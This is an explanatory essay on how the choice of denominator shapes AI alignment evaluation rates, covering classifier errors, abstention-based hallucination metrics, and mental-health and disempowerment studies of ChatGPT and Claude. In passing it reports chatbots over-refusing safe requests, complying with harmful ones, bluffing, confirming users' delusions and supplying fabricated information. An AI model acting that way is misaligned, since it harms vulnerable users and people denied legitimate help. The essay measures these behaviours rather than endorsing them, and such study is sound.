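# How the choice of reference population changes conclusions in AI alignment evaluations

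## Rates, denominators and reference populations

An AI alignment evaluation measures how often an AI system behaves in ways that its developers or users do not want, such as helping with a dangerous request, refusing a harmless one, or confidently stating something false. The results are nearly always rates. The numerator is the number of times the behavior occurs, and the denominator might be the number of users, messages or attempted attacks. Two teams can observe the same events and publish correct percentages that differ by a factor of a hundred because they used different denominators. Disputes over whether one model is safer than another, or whether a system is getting worse, often depend on the choice of denominator.

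In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people use a chatbot in one week, hold 4,000 conversations and send 20,000 messages. Of those messages, 200 ask for something harmful. The chatbot complies with 40 and refuses the other 160. The 40 harmful replies occur in 20 conversations, held by 10 people.

| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 40 / 20,000 | 0.2% |
| Harmful requests | 40 / 200 | 20% |
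| All conversations | 20 / 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All users | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |

The numerator shrinks in the last two rows because the unit of analysis (what counts as one case) has changed. A conversation with five harmful replies, for example, counts once. The user rate is the one needed to find out how many people received a harmful reply. Checking the chatbot's refusal training requires the 20% rate, which excludes the 19,800 messages that contained nothing to refuse.

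The per-message rate is the 20% rate among harmful requests multiplied by the base rate, which is how common a condition is in a population. Here 1% of messages are harmful requests, so the per-message rate is 20% of 1%, or 0.2%. If harmful requests rose to 2% of messages, the per-message rate would double with no change in the chatbot.

The reference population is the set of people, prompts, situations or judgments that a rate is meant to describe, and it is usually larger than the set anybody examined. Suppose reviewers have time to read only 2,000 of the 20,000 messages. If they choose them at random, they should expect about four harmful replies but could easily find one or eight by chance, so their estimate could range from 0.05% to 0.4%. If they read only the messages that users complained about, the rate will be far higher and will apply only to those messages. Even a full count of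 this week's messages describes next month's only if users ask for similar things.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, raise the same issue. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at NIST, the US standards institute, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance across the wider population of similar questions). Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the benchmark questions are only a sample of that population. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

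The choice of unit also affects how much evidence there seems to be. In a small study, *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) ran three models on 18 test prompts about conflicting instructions, producing 54 outputs. Reynolds computed uncertainty over the 18 prompts because treating the outputs as 54 independent cases would overstate the evidence. If all three models fail on one badly worded prompt, that is closer to one observation than to three. The denominator can also change after the models have been run. On pairs of related prompts, the models passed 12 of 24 eligible cells, but Reynolds came to doubt the answer key for one pair. Excluding that pair's three cells raises the pass rate from 50% to 57% (12 of 21), although the models' outputs are the same.

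### Error rates for classifiers

Suppose the chatbot's developer adds a classifier, a second model that flags harmful requests. In the same invented week, it correctly flags 180 of the 200 harmful requests and wrongly flags 198 of the 19,800 harmless messages. These counts give three standard measures, which differ mainly in their denominators.

| Measure | Divides by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | All truly harmful requests | 180 / 200 = 90% |
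| False positive rate | All truly harmless messages | 198 / 19,800 = 1% |
| Positive predictive value | All flagged messages | 180 / 378 = 48% |

So the developer can truthfully report that the classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless messages, and a user whose message it has just flagged can truthfully reply that most flags are wrong. Harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, and a small fraction of a very large group is still a lot of messages. With s for sensitivity, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate, the relation is:

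positive predictive value = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the same classifier would have a positive predictive value of 99%. Sensitivity and the false positive rate do not depend on the base rate in this way, which is a good reason to report them, but they do depend on the kinds of messages in each class. A test whose harmless prompts all mention poisons or weapons will produce a higher false positive rate than a week of ordinary traffic.

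Low base rates also inflate the apparent accuracy of judges, the people or models that decide whether a response counts as harmful. Reynolds had a language model judge the 54 outputs and compared its labels with his own. They agreed on safety risk 72% of the time, but a judge that labelled every output "not risky" would have agreed with him 80% of the time. The language model found none of the 11 outputs that Reynolds had marked as risky. One person's labels on 54 outputs are weak evidence about model judges in general, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare harm.

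### Overall rates as weighted averages

Any overall rate is an average of subgroup rates, each weighted by the subgroup's share of the cases:

overall rate = (share of group 1 × rate in group 1) + (share of group 2 × rate in group 2) + …

The overall failure rate is the average of the subgroup failure rates, weighted by the number of cases in each subgroup. It can therefore change when the mix of cases changes, even if every subgroup's rate stays the same.

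In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis revised its benchmark of factual knowledge to remove saturated questions, which are too easy to tell strong models apart. Most models score lower on the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, than on the earlier one. The company says that the dataset changed and the models did not get worse.

A shift in the mix of prompts can also reverse a comparison. In an invented example, two models each handle 10,000 prompts, some ordinary and some hard.

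| | Ordinary prompts | Hard prompts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% of 9,000 fail (90) | 30% of 1,000 fail (300) | 3.9% |
| Model B | 0.5% of 5,000 fail (25) | 20% of 5,000 fail (1,000) | 10.25% |

Model B fails less often than Model A on both ordinary and hard prompts. Its overall failure rate is still more than twice Model A's, because half of its prompts were hard, compared with a tenth of Model A's.

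Scoring both models on the same mix of prompts fixes the comparison. With A's mix of nine ordinary prompts to one hard, A still fails 3.9% of the time and B would fail 2.45%. With B's even split, A would fail 15.5% and B 10.25%. In this example, B fails less often whichever common mix is used, though the size of its lead varies. If h is the share of hard prompts, A's failure rate in percent is 1 + 29h and B's is 0.5 + 19.5h, which is lower for every h from 0 to 1. We can also split the original gap of 6.35 percentage points into the part due to performance and the part due to prompt mix. If we weight the differences in performance by the average of the two mixes, and the difference in mix by the average of the two models' rates, B's better performance lowers its overall failure rate by 3.35 points relative to A's, and its harder prompts raise it by 9.7.

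The raw totals are still useful for planning. Whoever runs Model B has to deal with 1,025 failures, and a staffing plan based on 2.45% would fall badly short. Adjusting for the mix would be a mistake if B had more hard prompts because it steered ordinary conversations towards dangerous subjects. B would then have partly caused the mix, and the adjustment would leave part of the harm out of the comparison.

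Testing two models on the same mix of requests does less to settle which is better when each model wins on one subgroup. Imagine a permissive model that complies with 20% of unsafe requests and refuses 2% of safe ones, and a cautious model that complies with 5% of unsafe requests and refuses 10% of safe ones. If a tenth of the test requests are unsafe, the permissive model has the lower total error rate, 3.8% against 9.5%. If half are unsafe, the cautious model does, 7.5% against 11%. Reynolds points out that refusal benchmarks divide over-refusals by safe items and under-refusals by unsafe ones, and that any score merging the two rates depends on an assumed base rate of unsafe items and a judgment of how bad each error is. No mix is neutral, so an evaluator has to choose one that resembles the intended use or report both rates.

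Statisticians call the reversal between Models A and B Simpson's paradox. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) defines it as a change in the relationship between two variables (from positive to negative, say, or from none to some) when the population is split into sub-populations. The milder variants, in which an effect vanishes in the total without reversing, probably matter more in practice. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) gives an alignment example. It examined whether training that targets a model's bias on one attribute worsens its bias on others. The researchers found no such effect when they pooled all test contexts. When they separated out the ambiguous contexts, they found significant deterioration in those contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status.

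### Questions a model declines to answer

In honesty tests, a model can change the denominator by declining to answer. For example, with invented numbers, two models face the same 100 questions. Model A gets 50 right and 40 wrong, and abstains on 10. Model B gets 10 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 70.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers / all questions | 40 / 100 = 40% | 20 / 100 = 20% |
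| Wrong answers / attempted questions | 40 / 90 = 44% | 20 / 30 = 67% |
| Wrong answers / questions not answered correctly | 40 / 50 = 80% | 20 / 90 = 22% |

B looks twice as good on the first row, which gives the chance that a person who asks the model one of these questions gets a false answer. This rate suits anyone concerned with how much misinformation a system produces, but a model that never answers scores a perfect zero. A looks better on the second row, which gives the chance that an answer is wrong once the model has offered one. Someone reading an answer needs to know this rate. But A attempted 90 questions and B only 30, so the denominators cover different questions and the problem of unequal mixes returns. If B happened to attempt the 30 hardest, its 67% error rate is a poor guide to how it compares with A. Scoring both models on the questions that both attempted would help,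 but it would ignore the rest.

The third row measures overconfidence, which is how often the model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. B does well because it usually gives no answer.

The literature uses the name "hallucination rate" for more than one of these rates. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) uses it for the first row and calls the second the error rate among answered questions. Multiplying the second rate by coverage, the share of questions attempted, gives the first. For A, a 44% error rate times 90% coverage gives 40%. The paper says that accuracy on answered questions "must always be read together with coverage". *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for the third row, with partly correct answers included in the denominator. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in medical assistants, also divides by incorrect responses only,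 and counts refusals among them.

The choice of denominator makes a large difference on real models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the benchmark's questions and answered 67.2% correctly, with a hallucination rate of 72.6%. That rate covers only the 32.8% of questions that the model did not get right, so wrong answers made up about 24% of all questions and 25% of those attempted. A reader who took 72.6% as a share of all questions would conclude that the model is wrong most of the time. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a news item on an AI education site, makes this mistake when it defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which cannot be shares of the same total because they add up to more than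 100%. Under the benchmark's own definition, the 88% is roughly 40% of all questions.

Jackson and colleagues also publish a net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones as a percentage of all questions. A would score plus 10 and B minus 10. This score penalizes errors but not abstentions. A model that abstained every time would score 0, and they acknowledge that this would have put it fourth of the 36 models they tested. Plain accuracy has the opposite flaw. It encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews influential benchmarks for this kind of right-or-wrong grading, which it argues rewards bluffing.

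### Incident counts without exposure

All these examples had a known denominator, but reports of harm from deployed systems often lack one. Public databases collect thousands of AI incidents, mostly from news stories, and the yearly totals are rising. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that such totals cannot be interpreted without exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for the harm to occur. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, but reporting or detection may also have improved, or twice as many systems may be in use. These explanations call for different policies, and we cannot tell from the count alone which is correct.

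Self-driving cars are the easy case, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. For deepfakes no agreed unit of exposure exists. For hiring software, Santoro notes, nearly every large employer uses some, but nobody knows how many individual decisions it shapes. Medicine is the case he finds hardest, and he sets out three candidates for the denominator of a clinical harm rate:

- Every model inference, meaning each output the system generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. This captures all the activity, but one hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, and current records cannot trace which of them affected the patient.
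- Every AI-assisted decision, where the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. This ties the count to moments when AI shapes care. Most health records do not log such decisions yet, though they could.
- Every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Hospitals could approximate this from existing data, but it treats an encounter where AI played a trivial part the same as one where it drove the diagnosis.

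Suppose a hypothetical hospital has 12 adverse outcomes across 300,000 inferences, 6,000 assisted decisions and 2,000 encounters. The rate is 4 per 100,000 inferences, 2 per 1,000 decisions or 6 per 1,000 encounters. Santoro adds that each choice of denominator implies a different theory of who is responsible. He also notes that none of these rates would show that AI caused the outcomes, because that would require a controlled comparison with unassisted care. He wants the denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway, so that an acceptable average does not hide a high rate in one group.

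Some evidence from self-driving cars supports the worry about raw counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares news-based incident records with the collision reports that California requires, sorting periods into phases such as "rare" or "rapid expansion". According to the paper's conference summary, phases inferred from the news-based records alone matched the official data barely better than chance (kappa = 0.062, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The test was hard because the 75 incidents were spread over 128 months, most of which had none. The study is also not independent support, since Santoro advised the wider project it belongs to.

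His strongest phrasing, that a numerator without a denominator is "uninterpretable", goes a little too far. A count cannot show whether a technology is becoming more dangerous per use, but it can set a minimum for the total harm, which a rate alone cannot do. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm among US users who raised it. The figures are rough extrapolations, largely from one company's data. Conversations in which users sought support over self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and those with a bad response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The rate of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%, even though 1.6 million more conversations had one.

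## Mental-health and disempowerment rates in everyday chatbot use

Public incident databases don't record how many people use a chatbot each week or how many messages they send, but the companies that run chatbots have these totals. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) uses them to estimate how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis. It gives a rate per user and a rate per message for each of three conditions.

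| Condition | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs) | 560,000 | 0.01% (possible signs) |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% (potentially heightened) | 1.2 million | 0.03% (potentially heightened) |

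The head counts assume 800 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI's chief executive had recently announced. The three groups together include between 1.2 million and about 3 million people, depending on how much they overlap. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare", while critics in a MyJoyOnline news report responded that a small percentage may still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Both descriptions are accurate, because OpenAI was describing the rate and the critics were describing the total.

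### Users and messages

For psychosis and mania, the message rate is one-seventh of the user rate. The ratio depends on how many of their messages the affected users devote to the subject:

message rate / user rate = (flagged messages per flagged user) / (average messages per user)

Suppose the average user sends 70 messages a week, an invented figure. An affected user would then send about 10 messages a week that show signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate is loose because OpenAI rounds its rates. A published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, and the true number of messages could be anywhere from 5 to 16.

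The same division would give a ratio of one-third for suicide, or about 23 messages per affected user, but this result is not valid because the two rates use different definitions. The user rate covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. The message rate also includes implicit signs and suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of suicide with or without a plan. Someone who hints at such thoughts without mentioning a plan adds to the message count but not the user count. The share of users would presumably be higher than 0.15% under the broader definition, but OpenAI did not publish it.

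News coverage often missed these distinctions. The Australian Psychological Society reported that 1.2 million users talk to ChatGPT about suicidal ideation each week, although that number comes from the narrower measure of suicidal planning or intent. The MyJoyOnline report listed suicidal thoughts among the signs covered by the 0.07% figure, which OpenAI had estimated for psychosis and mania alone.

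A single message may also be too small a unit of analysis. In a 2026 post about giving ChatGPT more context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI acknowledged that signals of risk can be "spread across messages". A classifier that reads one message at a time could miss a user at risk whose messages each look ordinary.

### How often ChatGPT responds badly

The rates so far describe what users write. The 0.07% includes both people in crisis who get a careful reply and those whose delusions ChatGPT endorses. To find out how often people in crisis receive a bad reply, we would also need the failure rate in these conversations.

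OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, cut the share of responses that did not fully comply with its guidelines by 65% in challenging mental-health conversations in real traffic. It published only this change in that failure rate, not the rate before the update, so the number of bad replies it prevented is unknown. In a million messages, about 100 show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the old model had replied badly to 20% of those, a 65% fall would reduce the bad replies from 20 to 7, whereas if it had replied badly to 2%, they would fall from 2 to fewer than 1.

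OpenAI measured the same update in two other ways, and the results look very different.

| Topic | Failures in automated test of hard conversations | Relative fall in that test | Fall in production traffic | Fall judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

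OpenAI reported the automated results as compliance rates, so the first row appeared as 92% for the new model and 27% for the old one. The three measures use different conversations, judges and comparison models, so readers can't infer from the 92% what share of distressed users get a good reply, or from the 39% that the update mostly failed.

The automated test contains more than 1,000 conversations per topic, which OpenAI chose because they were likely to draw a bad response. The company reasonably argues that relevant conversations are so rare in real traffic, and typical ones so easy to handle, that a test of ordinary cases would soon stop showing differences between models. It also warns that error rates on the test do not represent average production traffic.

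A new model can improve much more on a test of hard conversations than it does across all conversations. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of real mental-health conversations are as hard as those in the test. The old model fails on 73% of the hard conversations and 3% of the rest, and the new model fails on 8% and 2%. Failures on the hard conversations fall by 89%, but the overall failure rate falls by only 65%, from 6.5% to 2.3%. The overall reduction is smaller because the easier conversations make up most of the traffic and had less room to improve.

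Selection may also have made the old model look worse than it was. If OpenAI picked conversations in which that model had failed, its score would be low because of how the examples were chosen, and almost any different model would do better. The company says it selected the examples adversarially but does not say which model it used to find them.

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses and compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two measures compare it with the August version of GPT-5. If GPT-4o handled these conversations better than the August model did, the clinicians would find a smaller improvement even if they agreed with the automated grader about every response. The clinicians may also have been stricter. OpenAI's published numbers are not enough to distinguish these explanations. The news site DIGIT treated the measures as directly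 comparable, reporting that experts found a reduction of "just 39%" and using "however" to contrast this with the 65%. It also said the clinicians' comparison for suicide was with "the previous model".

The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, a level OpenAI calls fair. How much better that is than chance depends on how many responses they rejected, which OpenAI does not report. If each clinician rejected half the responses at random, two of them would agree 50% of the time. If each rejected a fifth at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 71% would be barely better than chance. Disagreement like this affects most human ratings of AI responses, and it means that a 39% fall can't be converted exactly into a number of people better served.

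An average over production traffic can hide a weakness in long conversations. OpenAI had said in an earlier post that its safeguards work more reliably in common, short exchanges and can degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but give a worse answer many messages later. If most exchanges are short, the average will mostly reflect the conversations where the safeguards work best. In its October announcement, OpenAI did assess long conversations separately, and estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable on a set chosen for its difficulty.

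### Finding rare conversations

The prevalence figures depend on software that searches huge numbers of harmless messages for a few worrying ones. OpenAI warns that with events this rare, "even small differences in how we measure them" can change the reported numbers considerably. It compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

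A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity has a false positive rate of 0.1%. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a million messages contain 100 true cases.

| | True cases | Other messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | about 1,000 | about 1,090 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of about 8%. Using the share of flagged messages as the prevalence would give 0.109%, about 11 times the true rate of 0.01%.

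Analysts can correct for this if they know the detector's error rates. With p for the share of messages flagged, s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate:

estimated prevalence = (p − f) / (s − f)

With the numbers above, the formula returns the true figure of 1 in 10,000, but only if the value for f is very accurate. If an analyst believes the false positive rate is 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, the estimate doubles to about 2 in 10,000. If the analyst believes it is 0.11%, the estimate falls below zero. Measuring a false positive rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point takes a very large, hand-checked sample of harmless messages.

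Errors also add up over a user's messages. Suppose one flagged message is enough to count a user, and the detector wrongly flags only one harmless message in 100,000. It would then wrongly flag about 0.07% of users who send 70 messages a week, the same as OpenAI's published rate for psychosis and mania. Scattered errors probably don't explain that rate, because they would also have to match the published rate of 0.01% of messages, and they could match both only if the average user sent about seven messages a week. Systematic errors are harder to rule out. For example, someone writing a long story about a character with delusions could trigger many false flags in one conversation.

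In its announcement, OpenAI gives no error rates for its detector and does not say whether it corrected the published rates for detection errors. It describes the rates as an initial analysis that may change materially. They support a rough estimate that the signs appear in one user in a thousand each week much better than they would support a comparison between 0.07% and, say, 0.10% a year later.

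### Comparing ChatGPT users with the general population

OpenAI introduces its figures by noting that emotional distress exists in every society, so a large user base will include some people in distress. This raises the question of whether ChatGPT users have worse mental health than other people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* presents the weekly rates alongside American survey results, including an estimate that 12.6% of people aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is 84 times OpenAI's weekly rate of 0.15%, but the two numbers differ in almost every respect.

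One figure covers a year and the other a week. Multiplying 0.15% by 52 gives a yearly figure of 7.8%, which would be right only if no one showed the signs in more than one week. If the same people showed them every week, the yearly figure would still be 0.15%. The actual figure is between the two, and finding it would require following users over time.

The survey result also covers only young adults in one country, while ChatGPT's users come from many age groups and countries. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu cites an earlier OpenAI statement that by May 2025 adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. A comparison group that matches the user base one year could therefore be wrong for the next.

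The definitions also differ, since "serious thoughts of suicide" is broader than explicit planning or intent. A survey asks every respondent, whereas OpenAI can count only people who raise the subject with ChatGPT. Many users in crisis presumably use it for homework or recipes and never mention how they feel.

A fair comparison would ask ChatGPT users and non-users of the same ages and countries the same questions about the past week. Even then, a higher rate among users would not show that ChatGPT had harmed them, since distress may lead people to seek out a chatbot. Testing whether ChatGPT causes harm would take a study that follows people from before they start using a chatbot, or an experiment that assigns chatbot use at random.

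### Company figures and outside checks

Before the October announcement, Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, called for more disclosure and argued that AI companies "will be more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively upon the company". Raicu quotes this passage and notes that the announcement's subtitle promotes a fall of 65% to 80% in poor responses. Adler published an opinion article in the *New York Times* the day after the announcement.

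The October figures don't fit this criticism well. OpenAI disclosed that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the August model had complied with OpenAI's own guidelines in only 27% of the hard psychosis and mania conversations. A company interested only in good publicity could have released just the improvements. Still, nobody outside OpenAI can recalculate the production figures, and they omit the absolute failure rate, which would show how many users the chatbot still serves badly.

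OpenAI also gives no earlier prevalence estimate, so nobody can tell whether such conversations were becoming more common. It may not have one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation republished by Khaleej Times, reports that the company's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI also cautions that later figures may not be directly comparable, because it keeps revising its definitions and tools. That caution is reasonable, but a trend will be hard to establish unless the company applies its old method alongside each new one for a while.

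Platformer hoped for updated data within six months to a year. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and new tests that simulate long conversations, but gave no new prevalence rates. In September, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put weekly users above one billion. If the October 2025 rates still held, one billion users would include 700,000 with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Both counts would be a quarter higher than in October 2025 because the number of users grew.

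The September release is a set of test conversations built with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts. OpenAI argues that most evaluations focus on emergencies and cover little of the full range of mental-health conversations, such as those about everyday stress or a difficult relationship. A model's score on crisis conversations therefore measures how it handles a small part of what people ask for.

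In August 2026 Transluce, an outside evaluator, published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model variants and 157 simulated users in crisis. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for three older models, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. These results agree with the direction of OpenAI's claims, and Transluce published its transcripts.

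The denominator is again a set of difficult cases. Transluce designed many of its simulated users as edge cases, so 36% is far above the share of ordinary conversations in which a model feeds a delusion. Testing every model with the same simulated users does allow a controlled comparison, which isn't possible with real traffic. However, Transluce could reach the older models only through the developer API, and they may have behaved differently in the consumer apps where people used them.

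### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

A study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude used the conversation as its unit and looked for a subtler kind of harm. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations, sampled at random from one week in December 2025. They searched for "disempowerment potential", which they divide into three types:

- Reality distortion, where the conversation could give the user false beliefs. In severe cases Claude confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information.
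- Value-judgment distortion, where the user hands moral judgments over to Claude, for example by asking it to decide whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion, where the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages that Claude wrote.

The researchers also rated circumstances that might make these outcomes more likely, including the user's vulnerability. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233, or 7.35% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe". Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rate at each level as a share of all conversations.

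| | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value-judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | about 1 in 300 |

The paper's abstract first reports that severe forms occur in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The results depend heavily on the severity level used. Reality distortion is more than four times as common as action distortion at the severe level, but less than half as common at the moderate level. Including moderate cases raises the share of conversations with at least one of the three types to between 0.9% and 1.9%, depending on how much the types overlap. There is a case for leading with the severe level, since its criteria describe behavior few people would defend.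 A moderate rating for action distortion can mean that someone regularly asks Claude what to do about a few significant decisions, which might be harmless.

Changing the denominator has a similar effect. Severe reality distortion appears in 0.076% of all conversations but in about 1% of those that passed the first filter. The lower figure estimates how often it occurs in Claude conversations generally, while the higher one is closer to the risk in conversations where it could plausibly occur.

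Sharma and colleagues' 0.076% is almost identical to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis and mania, but the similarity is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users who showed possible signs of illness, regardless of how ChatGPT replied, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's own replies could distort a person's beliefs. A user with 20 conversations in the week appears once in OpenAI's denominator and could appear up to 20 times in Sharma and colleagues' denominator.

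Sharma and colleagues convert their rates into daily numbers of conversations. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user. The conversion assumes that Claude's rates apply elsewhere, but they expect prevalence to vary substantially between providers because chatbots behave differently and attract different users.

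The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm, not just the potential for it. In 0.048% of conversations they found signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they found signs that a user had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. They note that these rates are probably underestimates because they could see only one conversation at a time. Someone who sends a message that Claude wrote and regrets it a week later may never go back and say so.

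The rare-event problem also affects this study. The researchers compared the classifier's ratings with those of one human labeler on 50 English-language conversations, each rated on seven scales. The two gave the same severity 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That agreement is respectable for such subjective ratings, but 50 conversations are too few to detect a small false positive rate. If the classifier wrongly rated reality distortion as severe in one in 150 of the conversations that passed the filter, those errors would account for well over half of the reported severe cases. The researchers warn against treating their results as precise estimates.

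### Rates by topic

The overall rates average over large differences between subjects. Counting moderate and severe cases of any type, Sharma and colleagues report disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% each for society and culture and for healthcare and wellness. The chart in Anthropic's summary gives somewhat higher figures for these subjects, about 9.5%, 6.2% and 5.6% respectively. It also shows about 3% for legal and government topics, 1.2% for business and finance, and close to zero for software development.

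Conversations about relationships are roughly four to nine times as likely to show disempowerment potential as conversations overall, based on rates of 8% and 0.9% to 1.9%, both of which include moderate cases. The headline rate of less than one in a thousand excludes moderate cases, so comparing the 8% with it would wrongly suggest that relationship conversations are a hundred times as risky as average.

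Software development makes up about 40% of Claude's conversations but accounts for almost none of the cases counted in the overall rate. A chatbot that behaved the same way on every subject, but with programming at only 20% of its conversations, would have an overall rate about a third higher. Part of any difference between Claude and a more general-purpose chatbot could therefore come from what people use them for. The published topic rates do not allow an exact adjustment, because many conversations fall under several topics and the topic shares add up to well over 100%.

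For someone deciding whether to ask Claude about a failing marriage, the rate for relationship conversations is clearly more useful than the overall rate, but it is still an average over people in very different situations. The study found that disempowerment potential generally rises with the severity of a user's vulnerability, so a rating that ignores the user's circumstances can miss that the same subject carries more risk for some people than for others.

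### The rising trend and the approval ratings

Sharma and colleagues drew two of the study's most quotable findings from a separate set of about 564,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, rather than from the random sample of 1.5 million. These findings are that disempowerment potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025, and that users rate conversations with disempowerment potential more favorably than average. They had little choice but to use rated conversations to measure the trend, because Anthropic deletes ordinary conversations after a limited period and keeps rated ones for longer.

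People who click the button are self-selected. Clicking it shares the full text of the conversation with Anthropic, which expects users to do so mainly when a conversation was notably good or bad. The filter kept 7.35% of random conversations but 21.6% of a sample of rated ones, so the rated conversations were much more likely to involve personal or sensitive matters. The paper says that the absolute rates in the two sets should not be compared, but its abstract reports the rising trend and the higher ratings without mentioning that they come from this smaller population.

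The rate of disempowerment potential can change among rated conversations while staying the same among ordinary ones. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in one month, of which 600 are complaints about failed tasks and 20 show disempowerment potential. A better model then cuts the complaints to 200 and changes nothing else. The 20 conversations are now 3.3% of the 600 rated ones, up from 2%.

The study's data suggest that something like this happened on a small scale. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.6% in November 2025. If that rise came entirely from fewer complaints about failed tasks, the share of every other kind of conversation would have grown by about a tenth. This could explain a slight rise in disempowerment potential but is far too small to explain a doubling.

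The researchers tested one other explanation, a shift in topics. High-risk subjects became more common among the rated conversations, but disempowerment potential also rose within those subjects, so the topic mix cannot account for the whole increase. They could not rule out that more vulnerable people had started giving feedback, or that users had become more willing to discuss personal problems. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released two new models, but it continued gradually over several months, and the researchers do not attribute it to any model. The data establish that the rated conversations changed, but showing the same change in ordinary Claude conversations would require random samples from at least two dates.

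The approval ratings also depend on who chooses to submit them. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of all rated conversations, and to a higher share of those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. People may like being told they are right, or dissatisfied users may be less willing to send a company the full text of an intimate conversation. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with each type of conversation, ordinary and intimate. If 3% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users rate ordinary conversations, 60% of those ratings are positive. If 3% of satisfied users but only 1% of dissatisfied users rate intimate conversations, about 82% of those ratings are positive, even though users are equally satisfied with both types.

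User ratings also miss problems that users have not noticed. When OpenAI used AI judges to look for misbehavior in real conversations, some of what they found appeared to be imperceptible to the people involved. Similarly, in the Claude ratings, conversations in which users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice and regretted it scored below the baseline, but those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief scored above it, presumably because they did not know the belief was false.

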